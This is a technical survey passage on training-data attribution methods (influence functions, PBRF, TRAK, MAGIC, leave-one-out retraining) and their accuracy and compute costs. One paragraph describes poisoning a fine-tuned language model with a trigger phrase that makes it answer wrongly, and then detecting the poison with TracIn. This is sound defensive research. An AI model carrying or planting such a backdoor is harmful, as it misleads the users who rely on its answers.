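Li and colleagues define influence by three choices: which number to measure on the query, what to do to the training example, and which training process then produces the new model. If $\theta$ stands for the original model's parameters and $\theta_i$ for those of the new model, the influence of example $z_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_i) - f(\theta)\big],$$

averaged over any randomness in training. The main methods make different choices:

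| Method | Number measured | Change to the example | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any | Remove it | Retrain |
| Influence function | Usually the loss | Raise its weight very slightly | Re-optimise near the trained model |
| Gradient dot product | Usually the loss | Raise its weight | Take one training step |
| TracIn | Usually the loss | Raise its weight | Add up the effects of steps along the run |

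Li and colleagues used their clothing-image classifier, a logistic regression trained on 20,000 FashionMNIST photographs, to test how much these choices matter. Its loss has a single minimum, which they could find almost exactly, so they could also compute the true effects of retraining. They changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training images.

Agreement is measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.5 means the rankings agree on 75% of pairs. The last column shows results from a similar experiment with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

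| Choice changed | Comparison | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number measured | Loss or soft margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Loss or hard margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| | Loss or logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change to the example | Removal or extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| | Removal or extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | One step or five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| | One step or inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 0.06 |

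The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because it always rises when the loss falls. The hard margin, which compares the correct class only with its strongest competitor, does not always do so. In the last row, the effect of one training step and the response given by the inverse Hessian, as in an influence function, put only about 52% of pairs in the same order. A gradient dot product and an influence function could therefore disagree this much even if both were accurate.

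Li and colleagues also measured approximation error by keeping all three choices fixed and comparing straight-line estimates with exact effects. For a single training step, the rankings agreed less as the step grew when they measured the loss or the hard margin, but still agreed well when they measured the logit, which is linear in the parameters of a logistic regression. The influence function also became less accurate as the extra weight increased. In the three-point regression, the gap between its estimate of −0.46 and the actual effect of −1.29 was approximation error.

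How well attribution works in practice can also depend on which number is measured. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had poisoned to make the model answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn. Poisoned examples made up 57% of the top 5% when they measured the loss on the whole response, and 95% when they measured the logit of the answer.

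Removing the top 10% of the logit-based ranking and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%, the same as removing all the poisoned examples. But the logit is not always the better choice. In a search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, using it improved TracIn's results but worsened those of an influence function.

### Early checks against retraining

The first checks on neural networks were encouraging. Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each of them in turn. The estimates closely matched the actual changes in the test image's loss.

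Koh and Liang then tested a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. For the 100 images with the largest estimates, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. This test was easier than it may seem, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the correlation left out all the images with small estimates. They also measured the actual changes by training the same network for another 30,000 steps without the image, instead of retraining from scratch.

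One of Koh and Liang's convex models shows how the influence function can fail even where theory suggests it should work. The model, a support vector machine, is a linear classifier whose loss falls in a straight line and becomes flat once an example is safely on the correct side. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the bend, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. Koh and Liang then rounded off the bend slightly in the influence calculation, without changing the classifier, and the correlation with retraining rose to 0.95. The earlier mismatch was clearly approximation error, since the retraining results had not changed.

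In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the query, the approximation to the inverse Hessian, and the strength of weight decay, which penalises large parameters. The cause remained unclear. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the metrics and procedures researchers use to check such estimates, starting with models that satisfy the formula's assumptions.

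The effect of removing a group of examples should be harder to predict than the effect of removing one, because the model changes more. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested influence functions on many kinds of groups in real datasets. The predicted effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual ones, even when the errors were large.

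Influence-function estimates can correlate closely with the real effects and still get their size wrong, because a correlation ignores scale. The estimates for the three points of the regression have a correlation of 0.99 with the real effects, although the largest effect is almost three times its estimate. Koh and colleagues also showed mathematically that the correlation need not be high in general, so good results on some datasets don't guarantee good results on another.

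### Where the gap comes from

In 2022, a group at the University of Toronto and MIT proposed that influence functions were mostly accurate and that researchers had been comparing them with the wrong thing. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the gap between an influence function and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

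1. Warm-start gap: retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from the one reached by continuing from the trained parameters.
2. Proximity gap: the damping term in the formula penalises movement away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. Non-convergence gap: if the original training stopped early, any further training changes the model, even with no example removed.
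4. Linearisation error: the influence function assumes that the effect grows in a straight line as the example loses weight.
5. Solver error: the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

We can see the warm-start gap in a model with two parameters, both starting at 0, and two training examples. The model fits example A when the first parameter is 1, and example B when the second is 1. Training on both examples ends at (1, 1). Retraining from scratch without B ends at (1, 0), because nothing moves the second parameter. But if we continue training from (1, 1) without B, nothing changes, because the model already fits A. The influence function also estimates that removing B has zero effect, since the gradient for B is zero at (1, 1).

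Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of models for images, text and tables of numbers. They compared the models' outputs on the training data at each stage between retraining and the influence function. For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the difference. The non-convergence gap was the largest for a small language model that they had stopped training after ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

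The non-convergence gap may also explain the CIFAR-10 result in the earlier table, where removing an image and giving it extra weight produced unrelated rankings. Li and colleagues define the two scores so that their signs should usually match, but they matched for only 5% to 11% of images. This would happen if re-optimising the network changed the query's loss in the same direction and by about the same amount whichever image they altered, and if that change was much larger than the effect of altering the image.

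More training shrinks the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay shrinks all five parts of the disagreement. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increases the linearisation error and widens the warm-start gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between the disagreement and network depth.

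### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence parts "gaps" and not "errors", because they are differences between the answers to different questions. They then define a quantity that has none of these gaps with the influence function, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the complete removal of example $z_i$, it gives the parameters that minimise

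$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta) \;-\; \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2,$$

where $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, whether or not training had converged. (Bae and colleagues use averages instead of sums, so their $\lambda$ is smaller by a factor of $n$.)

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to what they were. The second favours a higher loss on $z_i$, which is the opposite of training on that example. The third keeps the parameters near their trained values. Together, they make the PBRF a description of how the trained model would change if we raised its loss on one example while keeping the rest of its behaviour as stable as possible.

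The measure of change in the outputs, $D_j$, is a Bregman divergence. If $\hat y_j$ is the trained model's output on example $z_j$ and $y_j$ the new output, then

$$D_j = \ell_j(y_j) - \ell_j(\hat y_j) - \nabla \ell_j(\hat y_j)^\top (y_j - \hat y_j).$$

This is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at the old output. For half the squared error, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_j - \hat y_j)^2$, so the first term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the real labels. The trained parameters already minimise that term, so any change in them comes from removing $z_i$, not from extra training.

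In the three-point regression, the PBRF without damping gives the exact effect of removing (3, 6), a fall of 1.29 in the prediction. With $\lambda = 5$, it gives half of that. In the two-parameter model, retraining shows a change when B is removed, but the PBRF and the influence function do not.

On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence-function estimates of the change in test loss with three alternatives. The rank correlations were:

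| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The ordinary correlations with the PBRF were higher, between 0.81 and 0.99. The influence function was a good estimate of the PBRF but, in this test, had no visible relationship with retraining from scratch. The retraining column is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 20 removed examples, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, and with a single run per example, training noise could hide a real relationship.

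Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on handwritten digits. None of the gradient-based scores they tested correlated with average leave-one-out effects, but all correlated considerably with the effect of one additional training step. The second result is expected because a training step on an example moves the parameters along that example's gradient. Influence-function scores and plain gradient dot products also correlated strongly with each other, whereas Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between the corresponding exact effects. Heavy damping could explain the difference, because it makes the inverse Hessian scale all directions nearly equally.

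The PBRF has since become a common reference for testing influence functions. Grosse and colleagues adopted it as the target for large language models, where removing an example may not have a uniquely defined effect, and they checked EK-FAC against it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it to evaluate estimates for groups of examples.

### The objection from people who want to retrain

A developer considering deleting some data wants to know how the retrained model will behave, but the PBRF does not describe that model. This is the main complaint in an online essay, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, which discusses the work of Bae and colleagues. One commenter on the essay points out that a model that learned an example and was then pushed away from it is not the same as a model that never learned it. According to the essay, influence functions are mainly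 useful for suggesting hypotheses about which changes to the data would alter a model's behaviour, because there is no strong evidence that they predict the results reliably.

Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding wrong labels, don't need the exact effect of retraining. The essay cites a test in which they changed 10% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, and the most suspicious 10% of examples contained about 60% of the changed ones. They also argue that when a network has not converged, retraining mixes the effect of removing an example with the separate effect of training for longer. This objection is fair for continued training, but it matters less for someone who will retrain from scratch on the usual schedule.

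Influence functions do predict some results of retraining. The linear datamodeling score measures how well predictions agree with retrained models, and ASTRA scores around 0.5, far above chance. In another success, added to the essay later, influence functions suggested that a language model trained on "A is B" would not learn "B is A", and separate experiments confirmed this.

The objection still applies to evaluations that use only the PBRF. A close match with the PBRF shows that a solver has computed the formula accurately, which is useful for comparing solvers, but not how a model will behave after retraining without the data. A developer who needs to know that should look for tests that include retraining.

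### Leave-one-out retraining of a language model

Li and colleagues, who developed the LoRIF method for compressing stored gradients, ran a direct test. They fine-tuned GPT2-small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and, before computing any scores, chose 50 of them at random to remove. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for 2,550 runs in total. All 51 models for a seed had the same starting parameters and the same data order, with a gap where the removed passage would have been.

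They then averaged both the measured changes in loss and the scores over the seeds. For each of 487 queries, they ranked the 50 passages by average score and by the average effect of removing them. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

This is good evidence that influence functions contain information about real leave-one-out effects in a language model, even though they more naturally approximate the PBRF. But a correlation of 0.4 leaves the order of most individual passages uncertain. The correlation is probably lowered in part by noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, account only for variation in the choice of queries. A different set of 50 passages could change both correlations by more than these intervals indicate.

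Li and colleagues also removed larger groups from the full set of 232,585 passages, for ten queries and three seeds. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF scored as most helpful raised the perplexity on the query by 0.87 on average. Removing the highest-scoring quarter of the data raised it by 13.1, and removing the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it by 4.2.

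The last result is especially convincing because those models also trained for fewer steps, which would normally make their predictions worse. The scores therefore have the right direction for large groups. The differences between LoRIF and LoGRA were much smaller, and for 128 passages they were too small to tell which method was better.

### Removing a grammatical rule from the training data

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed all the sentences they could find with a particular property, retrained the model, and checked that it no longer learned that property. They then tested whether influence functions for the original model would find the removed sentences.

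They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Four of the properties were grammatical, such as reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore" that usually need a negation. They tested each with pairs of sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", checking whether the model gave the correct one a higher probability. With the largest corpus, the model got 86% of the pairs with words like "anymore" right. A model trained without the relevant sentences got only 54% right, which is close to guessing.

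The attribution test used only queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Each training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of the query minus its influence on the incorrect version. With the best method for each property, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few", about half for two other properties, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns. An ordinary keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, because the two versions of the query differ only in the pronoun.

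K-FAC did best on grammar, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. This agrees with the evidence from TRAK that curvature matters, although the comparison here is with sentence content rather than measured effects.

Facts were harder. Removing sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one, only lowered accuracy on facts from Wikipedia from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the text, the full model got just 261 right that the filtered model got wrong. For these, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one, and many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the way they normalised gradients gave such short texts too much weight.

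The remaining 74% is not an error rate, because a sentence can help a model learn something without containing the property itself. "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help it learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct, and most of the unexpected results for grammar were related in this way. For facts, the filter had often also removed sentences with only one of the two names, so it is impossible to tell from the retrained model which kind of sentence mattered.

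Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed and scored a sample of about five million sentences, so some influential sentences may be missing from the rankings. Testing whether the unexpected sentences matter would require removing them and retraining again. A concurrent study by William Dai and others, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. Removing the most influential sentences that the study's filters had not matched reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

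## What each method costs and how retraining can be made cheaper

Leave-one-out retraining needs more compute with every training example, and MAGIC, which goes back through the whole training run, needs more with every prediction it explains. Training on random subsets avoids both problems but takes thousands of runs. The method that needs the least compute therefore depends on how many predictions someone wants to explain, and whether it is feasible depends on how much compute a single run takes.

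### How the costs grow

Some methods also need things that only the developer has. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access. A developer with the training code can retrain. Someone with saved checkpoints and the learning rates, but not the code, can trace the training run without repeating it. Someone who downloads an open model usually has only the final model. All three also need the training data, which many publishers of open models don't release.

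| Method | More training examples | More queries | More seeds | Storage | Access besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One more run each | Almost free | Multiply the cost | Models, or their outputs | Training code |
| Random subsets | Same number of runs, but longer ones | Almost free | Each run already has its own | Models or outputs, and the list of subsets | Training code |
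| Datamodels | More runs, depending on how many examples matter | One more regression each | Each run already has its own | Models or outputs, and the list of subsets | Training code |
| TRAK | One more gradient per model | One more gradient per model | Multiply the cost | Compressed gradients for each model | Final model, plus training code to average over several |
| EK-FAC | More gradients | One more gradient each, and a comparison with every training gradient | Multiply the cost | Curvature, and sometimes gradients | Final model |
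| TracIn | One more gradient per checkpoint | One more gradient per checkpoint | Multiply the cost | Checkpoints | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| SOURCE | More gradients at each checkpoint | One more gradient per segment, and a comparison with the training gradients | Multiply the cost | Checkpoints and curvature | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| MAGIC | A longer run to go back through | One more backward pass each | Multiply the cost | A small share of the run's states at a time | Training code that reproduces the run exactly |

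For the retraining-based methods, running queries takes little computation compared with training the models. Running 4,000 models on 10,000 queries takes 40 million forward calculations. A training run that takes a CIFAR-10 network through its 50,000 photographs 12 times uses the equivalent of about 1.8 million, if a backward calculation counts as two forward ones. The queries therefore add the equivalent of about 22 such runs to the 2,800 that training takes.

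Storage can be a bigger problem. The ResNet-9 that Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 10 million parameters, so 4,000 copies take up about 160 gigabytes. Storing only the models' outputs takes a thousandth of that space, but then every new query requires training the models again. TRAK's compressed gradients for CIFAR-10, at 20,000 numbers per image, take up about 4 gigabytes for one model and 400 gigabytes for a hundred models.

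### The count for 50,000 photographs

Suppose someone has 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, and wants to explain either one prediction or all 10,000 predictions on the test set. The costs in run-equivalents, where a run on half the data counts as one half, are roughly:

| Method | One query | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one seed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Leave-one-out, standard deviation of 0.1 | 5 million | 5 million |
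| Random subsets | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Datamodels | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| MAGIC | 3 to 5 | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| TRAK or EK-FAC | 60 to 500 | 60 to 500 |

The figure of 5 million is Feldman and Zhang's order-of-magnitude estimate, and a more careful count gives at most 1.25 million. The figure for random subsets is their 4,000 runs, each on 70% of the data.

To compute datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues did 300,000 training runs on half the data, which is equivalent to 150,000 runs on the full dataset. They also did the equivalent of 150,000 full runs on subsets of 10%, another 150,000 on subsets of 20%, and 450,000 on subsets of 75%, for a total of about 900,000. The most useful subset size varies from case to case, so someone starting on a new dataset might have to train models at more than one size.

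The last two rows use a comparison by Ilyas and Engstrom. One MAGIC query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, or three to five times as long as training the model. They estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, which comes to 5 to 25 hours. But the total time for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows, because most of it is spent processing the training data.

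TRAK can take less compute than this. In the 2023 comparison by Park and colleagues, training a network on half of CIFAR-10 took about half a minute, and TRAK with 20 networks took 20 minutes in total, or about 20 run-equivalents.

For a single query, random subsets take 560 to 930 times as much compute as MAGIC. MAGIC's total grows with each query, and it reaches the 2,800 training runs needed for random subsets after 560 queries at five run-equivalents per query, or about 930 queries at three. On Ilyas and Engstrom's figures, it reaches the total for TRAK and EK-FAC after only 20 to 100 queries. It stays below the total for datamodels until somewhere between 30,000 and 50,000 queries, and Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels for 60,000.

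Combining queries, as Chen and colleagues do, moves the crossing point but reduces accuracy. Their SPELL method got about half of MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) with a fifth as many backward passes. If that one-fifth ratio held for 10,000 queries, the backward passes would take 6,000 to 10,000 run-equivalents, still more than retraining on random subsets. They tested at most 1,000 queries, and with a fixed number of passes the scores got worse as they added queries.

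The methods in the table also differ in accuracy and in what they measure. With 4,000 runs, random subsets detect only large effects, and MAGIC's scores apply to one particular run. Averaging those scores over ten seeds to predict how a newly trained model would behave takes ten times as much compute, so random subsets require less compute than MAGIC after about 56 to 93 queries.

With small image classifiers, there is little reason to avoid retraining, even when it takes hundreds of thousands of runs. Ilyas and colleagues could train 40,000 networks a day on half of CIFAR-10, using one machine with eight A100s. At that speed, 4,000 runs on 70% of the data would take three to four hours, and the 300,000 runs for datamodels would take about a week.

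### When a single run is expensive

Suppose that training a language model takes a month on a large cluster. Retraining on random subsets would then take 233 years. Leaving out each of 50,000 documents in turn would take over 4,000 years with one seed, and 50,000 documents are a tiny part of a modern training set. MAGIC would take three to five months for a single query. Lee and colleagues found that its scores for a full run barely predicted the results of retraining, even on a much smaller language model.

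Gradient-based methods lose much of their compute advantage over retraining when the model is a language model. Training a CIFAR-10 network might take 12 passes through its photographs, so computing one gradient for each photograph adds little compute by comparison. Training a language model often takes only one pass through its text. Computing one gradient for every text then takes about as much compute as the whole training run, because training consists of the same calculation.

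TRAK, EK-FAC and similar methods go through the training set once or twice more after training has finished. For fine-tuning, these extra passes often take more compute than the training itself, according to *Traceprop* (2026). *Traceprop* instead records compressed gradients during training, when they are computed anyway. This requires planning for attribution before the run starts.

Gradient-based methods also differ widely in running time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports how long each stage took on a language model. In the smaller of its two set-ups, EK-FAC took 45 minutes to estimate the curvature and 87 minutes to score the training data. TRAK took 16 minutes in total, and a version of TracIn took about 20 minutes for each of eight checkpoints. Most of these times grow in proportion to the amount of training text.

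Better software helps to a limited extent. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. On four H200 graphics processors, the library ran a compressed version of EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, at 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, a billion tokens of fine-tuning data would take about four days, and a trillion tokens of pretraining data about 11 years. More processors would reduce the time but not the total compute.

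For very short runs, an approximation can be as accurate as MAGIC. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 passages for one epoch (16 steps), then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out a different random passage. AdamW-influence, an approximate method that follows the run, took less time than MAGIC, and its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC. The difference of 0.012 is too small to matter, so MAGIC's extra compute did not improve accuracy here, though 16 steps leave little time for an approximation's errors to build up.

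### Removing groups and whole sources

The simplest way to reduce the computation needed for retraining is to score groups of examples instead of single examples. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) divides the training set into $k$ groups, so leave-one-out retraining takes $k + 1$ runs instead of $n + 1$. With one seed, dividing the 50,000 photographs into 500 groups of 100 would require 501 runs.

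Measuring groups of photographs can reduce the number of seeds even more. An earlier estimate for CIFAR-10 was that it would take about 43,000 seeds to shrink the training noise to the size of a typical single photograph's effect. If the effects of photographs add up, a random group of 100 typically has about ten times the effect of a single photograph, because helpful and harmful photographs partly cancel. The number of seeds needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so about 430 would be enough. If all 100 photographs also have the same effect, the group's effect is 100 times as large, and about four seeds are enough.

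| What the runs leave out | Seeds for each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | 43,000 | 2 billion |
| Random groups of 100 | 430 | 215,000 |
| Groups of 100 with identical effects | 4.3 | 2,150 |

Real groups will fall between the last two rows. Grouping similar examples is therefore much better than grouping at random. It also handles duplicates, as long as all the copies end up in the same group.

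Ley and colleagues argue that the effect of a single example may not be well defined when a training set has billions of examples. A stable training procedure should produce nearly the same model with or without any one example, and some privacy techniques guarantee this. Calling the effect ill-defined seems too strong, since its average over many random seeds still exists, but that average may be too small to measure or matter.

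Scoring training examples in groups also speeds up gradient-based methods, because computing one gradient for a batch takes about as long as computing it for a single example. In tests on tables, images and text, Ley and colleagues found that grouping made influence functions, TracIn and TRAK up to 10 to 50 times faster, and that accuracy declined gradually as the groups grew.

A group score doesn't separate the effects of individual examples. One mislabelled photograph among 99 good ones may go unnoticed, and a score near zero could mean either that nothing in the group matters or that large effects cancelled out. Researchers can split an important group and retrain to narrow the search, but only if the group's total effect was large enough to detect.

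For language models, the natural groups to remove are often whole sources or types of text. In the experiment where Lee and colleagues removed one type of data at a time, each run continued training from a checkpoint that could solve 17 of the 200 arithmetic problems. Each run removed 3,200 blocks of text and made eight passes through the remaining blocks, about 22,400. They ran six versions with three seeds each. Four versions each removed a different type of arithmetic data, one removed web text, and one removed blocks at random.

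The 18 continuations used about 1.7 billion tokens in total, a little over half of the 3 billion in the full training run. They were enough to show that the model couldn't learn to solve the problems without the worked examples.

Removing a type of data also changes the proportions of what remains. Taking out some of the web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, and the model then solved 15 more problems than after random removal. Lee and colleagues point out that the larger share of arithmetic could explain this. Removing any one of the four arithmetic types lowers the share to about 43%, which could likewise reduce the number of problems solved. But this can't explain the result for worked examples, because removing the code or the sentences lowered the share just as much, and the model then solved at most nine fewer problems.

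The experiment needed so little compute because it started from a checkpoint. The drawback is that the model keeps everything it learned earlier, including from the type of data under test. Earlier training can matter a lot. In another experiment with smaller models, Lee and colleagues trained one model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26.

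Retraining from the start avoids this problem, and it is practical when the question is about one large body of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether writing about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves. A keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the text for midtraining, a later stage. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with others from the remaining text to keep the amount of training text the same. They conclude that discourse about AI can make alignment or misalignment self-fulfilling, meaning that models come to behave the way the texts portray AI.

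The filtered models did about as well as the others on tests of general ability, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain any change in behaviour. The filter was deliberately broad so that it would miss very little writing about AI, which meant it also removed other text. The comparison therefore measures the effect of everything removed and can't identify which documents were responsible.

### Small stand-in models

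Developers often test changes to the data on a small model and assume a large one will respond the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), this assumption mostly held. Khaddaj and colleagues put together ten training datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four from methods that select useful text. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each dataset and measured each model's loss on six test sets.

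The model with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute to train than the largest one, because it has 13 times fewer parameters and trained on about 13 times less text. Even so, the training datasets that gave it a low loss on a test set generally did the same for the largest model. The smallest model took 370 times less compute than the largest, and its results were still a good guide on four of the six test sets. They were much less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions and answers.

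A small model can stand in for a large one even if it does poorly at the task. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, HellaSwag and COPA, small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with those of the largest model. The loss can improve long before the model starts to choose the right answers, so it is more useful to measure than accuracy.

These results are good evidence about whole sources but much weaker evidence about single documents, because the ten datasets differed from one another by far more than one document. The small models also trained on less text, so a small model standing in for a large one would not be trained on most of the large model's documents. Agreement on the average loss for a test set does not guarantee agreement on each question. Agreement on individual questions was high for the great majority of HellaSwag questions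 but weaker for SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well small networks can attribute an image classifier's outputs to single training examples. They computed TRAK scores with small networks and checked how well the scores predicted the largest network's outputs after retraining on subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

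This is less impressive than it sounds, because a score of 0.21 is already low. If TRAK mostly detects the strongest and simplest effects, those may be the ones that small and large networks share. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate methods might behave differently. Small stand-ins also worked less well for selecting the largest language model's training data, where the benefit began to shrink once the stand-in used four times less compute.

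Using 175 times less compute would reduce the total for random subsets from the equivalent of 2,800 full training runs to 16. That would still take more than a year for the model that takes a month to train. Testing ten whole sources with one reduced-compute run each would take about 6% of a full run, or less than two days.

### Training further from the final model

Someone who has only the final model can't retrain it from scratch, but can continue training. Wei and colleagues propose the following measurement. Train the final model a little further on the full dataset, and separately on the dataset without example $z_i$. Then subtract the first result from the second:

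$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(\hat\theta + \Delta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta + \Delta)\big].$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the final parameters, $\Delta$ and $\Delta_{-i}$ are the changes from further training with and without the example, and the average is over seeds. Comparing two models that were both trained further, instead of comparing one of them with the original, removes the effect of training for longer.

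Continuing training takes less compute than retraining because each continuation can be short. Koh and Liang's check on a small network added 30,000 steps to the original 500,000, or 6%. At that rate, leaving out each of 50,000 examples takes about as much compute as 3,000 full training runs with one seed, or 30,000 with ten. Because the compute still grows with both the number of examples and the number of seeds, Wei and colleagues tested only 50 or 100 training examples for each dataset. They used 100 seeds, but 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

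Further training does not measure the same thing as retraining, as Wei and colleagues emphasise. Retraining measures what an example contributed to the model, while further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example's continued presence. The two can differ completely. In the earlier two-parameter model, retraining without example B changed the model, but continuing training without B did not.

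Further training is a fairer test for many gradient-based methods, since Wei and colleagues show that several of them approximate it mathematically. Dot products of gradients matched it well at first on tables of numbers, but less well as training continued. Influence functions worked better over longer training, although they never matched it as closely as the dot products did at their best. All the methods matched it considerably less well on CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. Someone with only the final model therefore has no reliable way to get the same measurement with much less computation.

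On some datasets, subtracting the result of further training on the full data left an error that changed from epoch to epoch. In their main experiments, Wei and colleagues instead subtract the average result over all the examples they left out. The scores therefore always add up to zero. They can rank the chosen examples but can't show whether those examples helped or hurt the prediction overall.

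### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier turns the features computed by the earlier layers into scores for each class. Training only this layer is very fast. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 once on the full dataset, kept its features fixed, and trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets. This made each run 720 times faster. The whole experiment would take about as much computation as five training runs on the full dataset, including the one for the original network, instead of 2,800.

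The shortcut of retraining only the last layer failed at its main task of finding memorised examples. It gave only 38 training images a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It still found 457 pairs in which a training image seemed to have a large influence on a test image, but the two images in most of those pairs looked nothing alike.

One reason is that the features had already been trained on all the images, so leaving out 30% of them when retraining the last layer hardly mattered. The new last layers reached 75.8% accuracy, almost exactly that of the original network, while networks trained from scratch on 70% of the data reached 72.3%. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. The last layer had over 200,000 parameters, enough to memorise images itself, but the features had already placed the unusual images close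 to others of the same class.

Retraining only the last layer is a sound method when it matches how the model was made. If a developer takes a network trained on other data and fits only a new last layer to 50,000 photographs, retraining that layer without one of the photographs removes everything the model learned from it.
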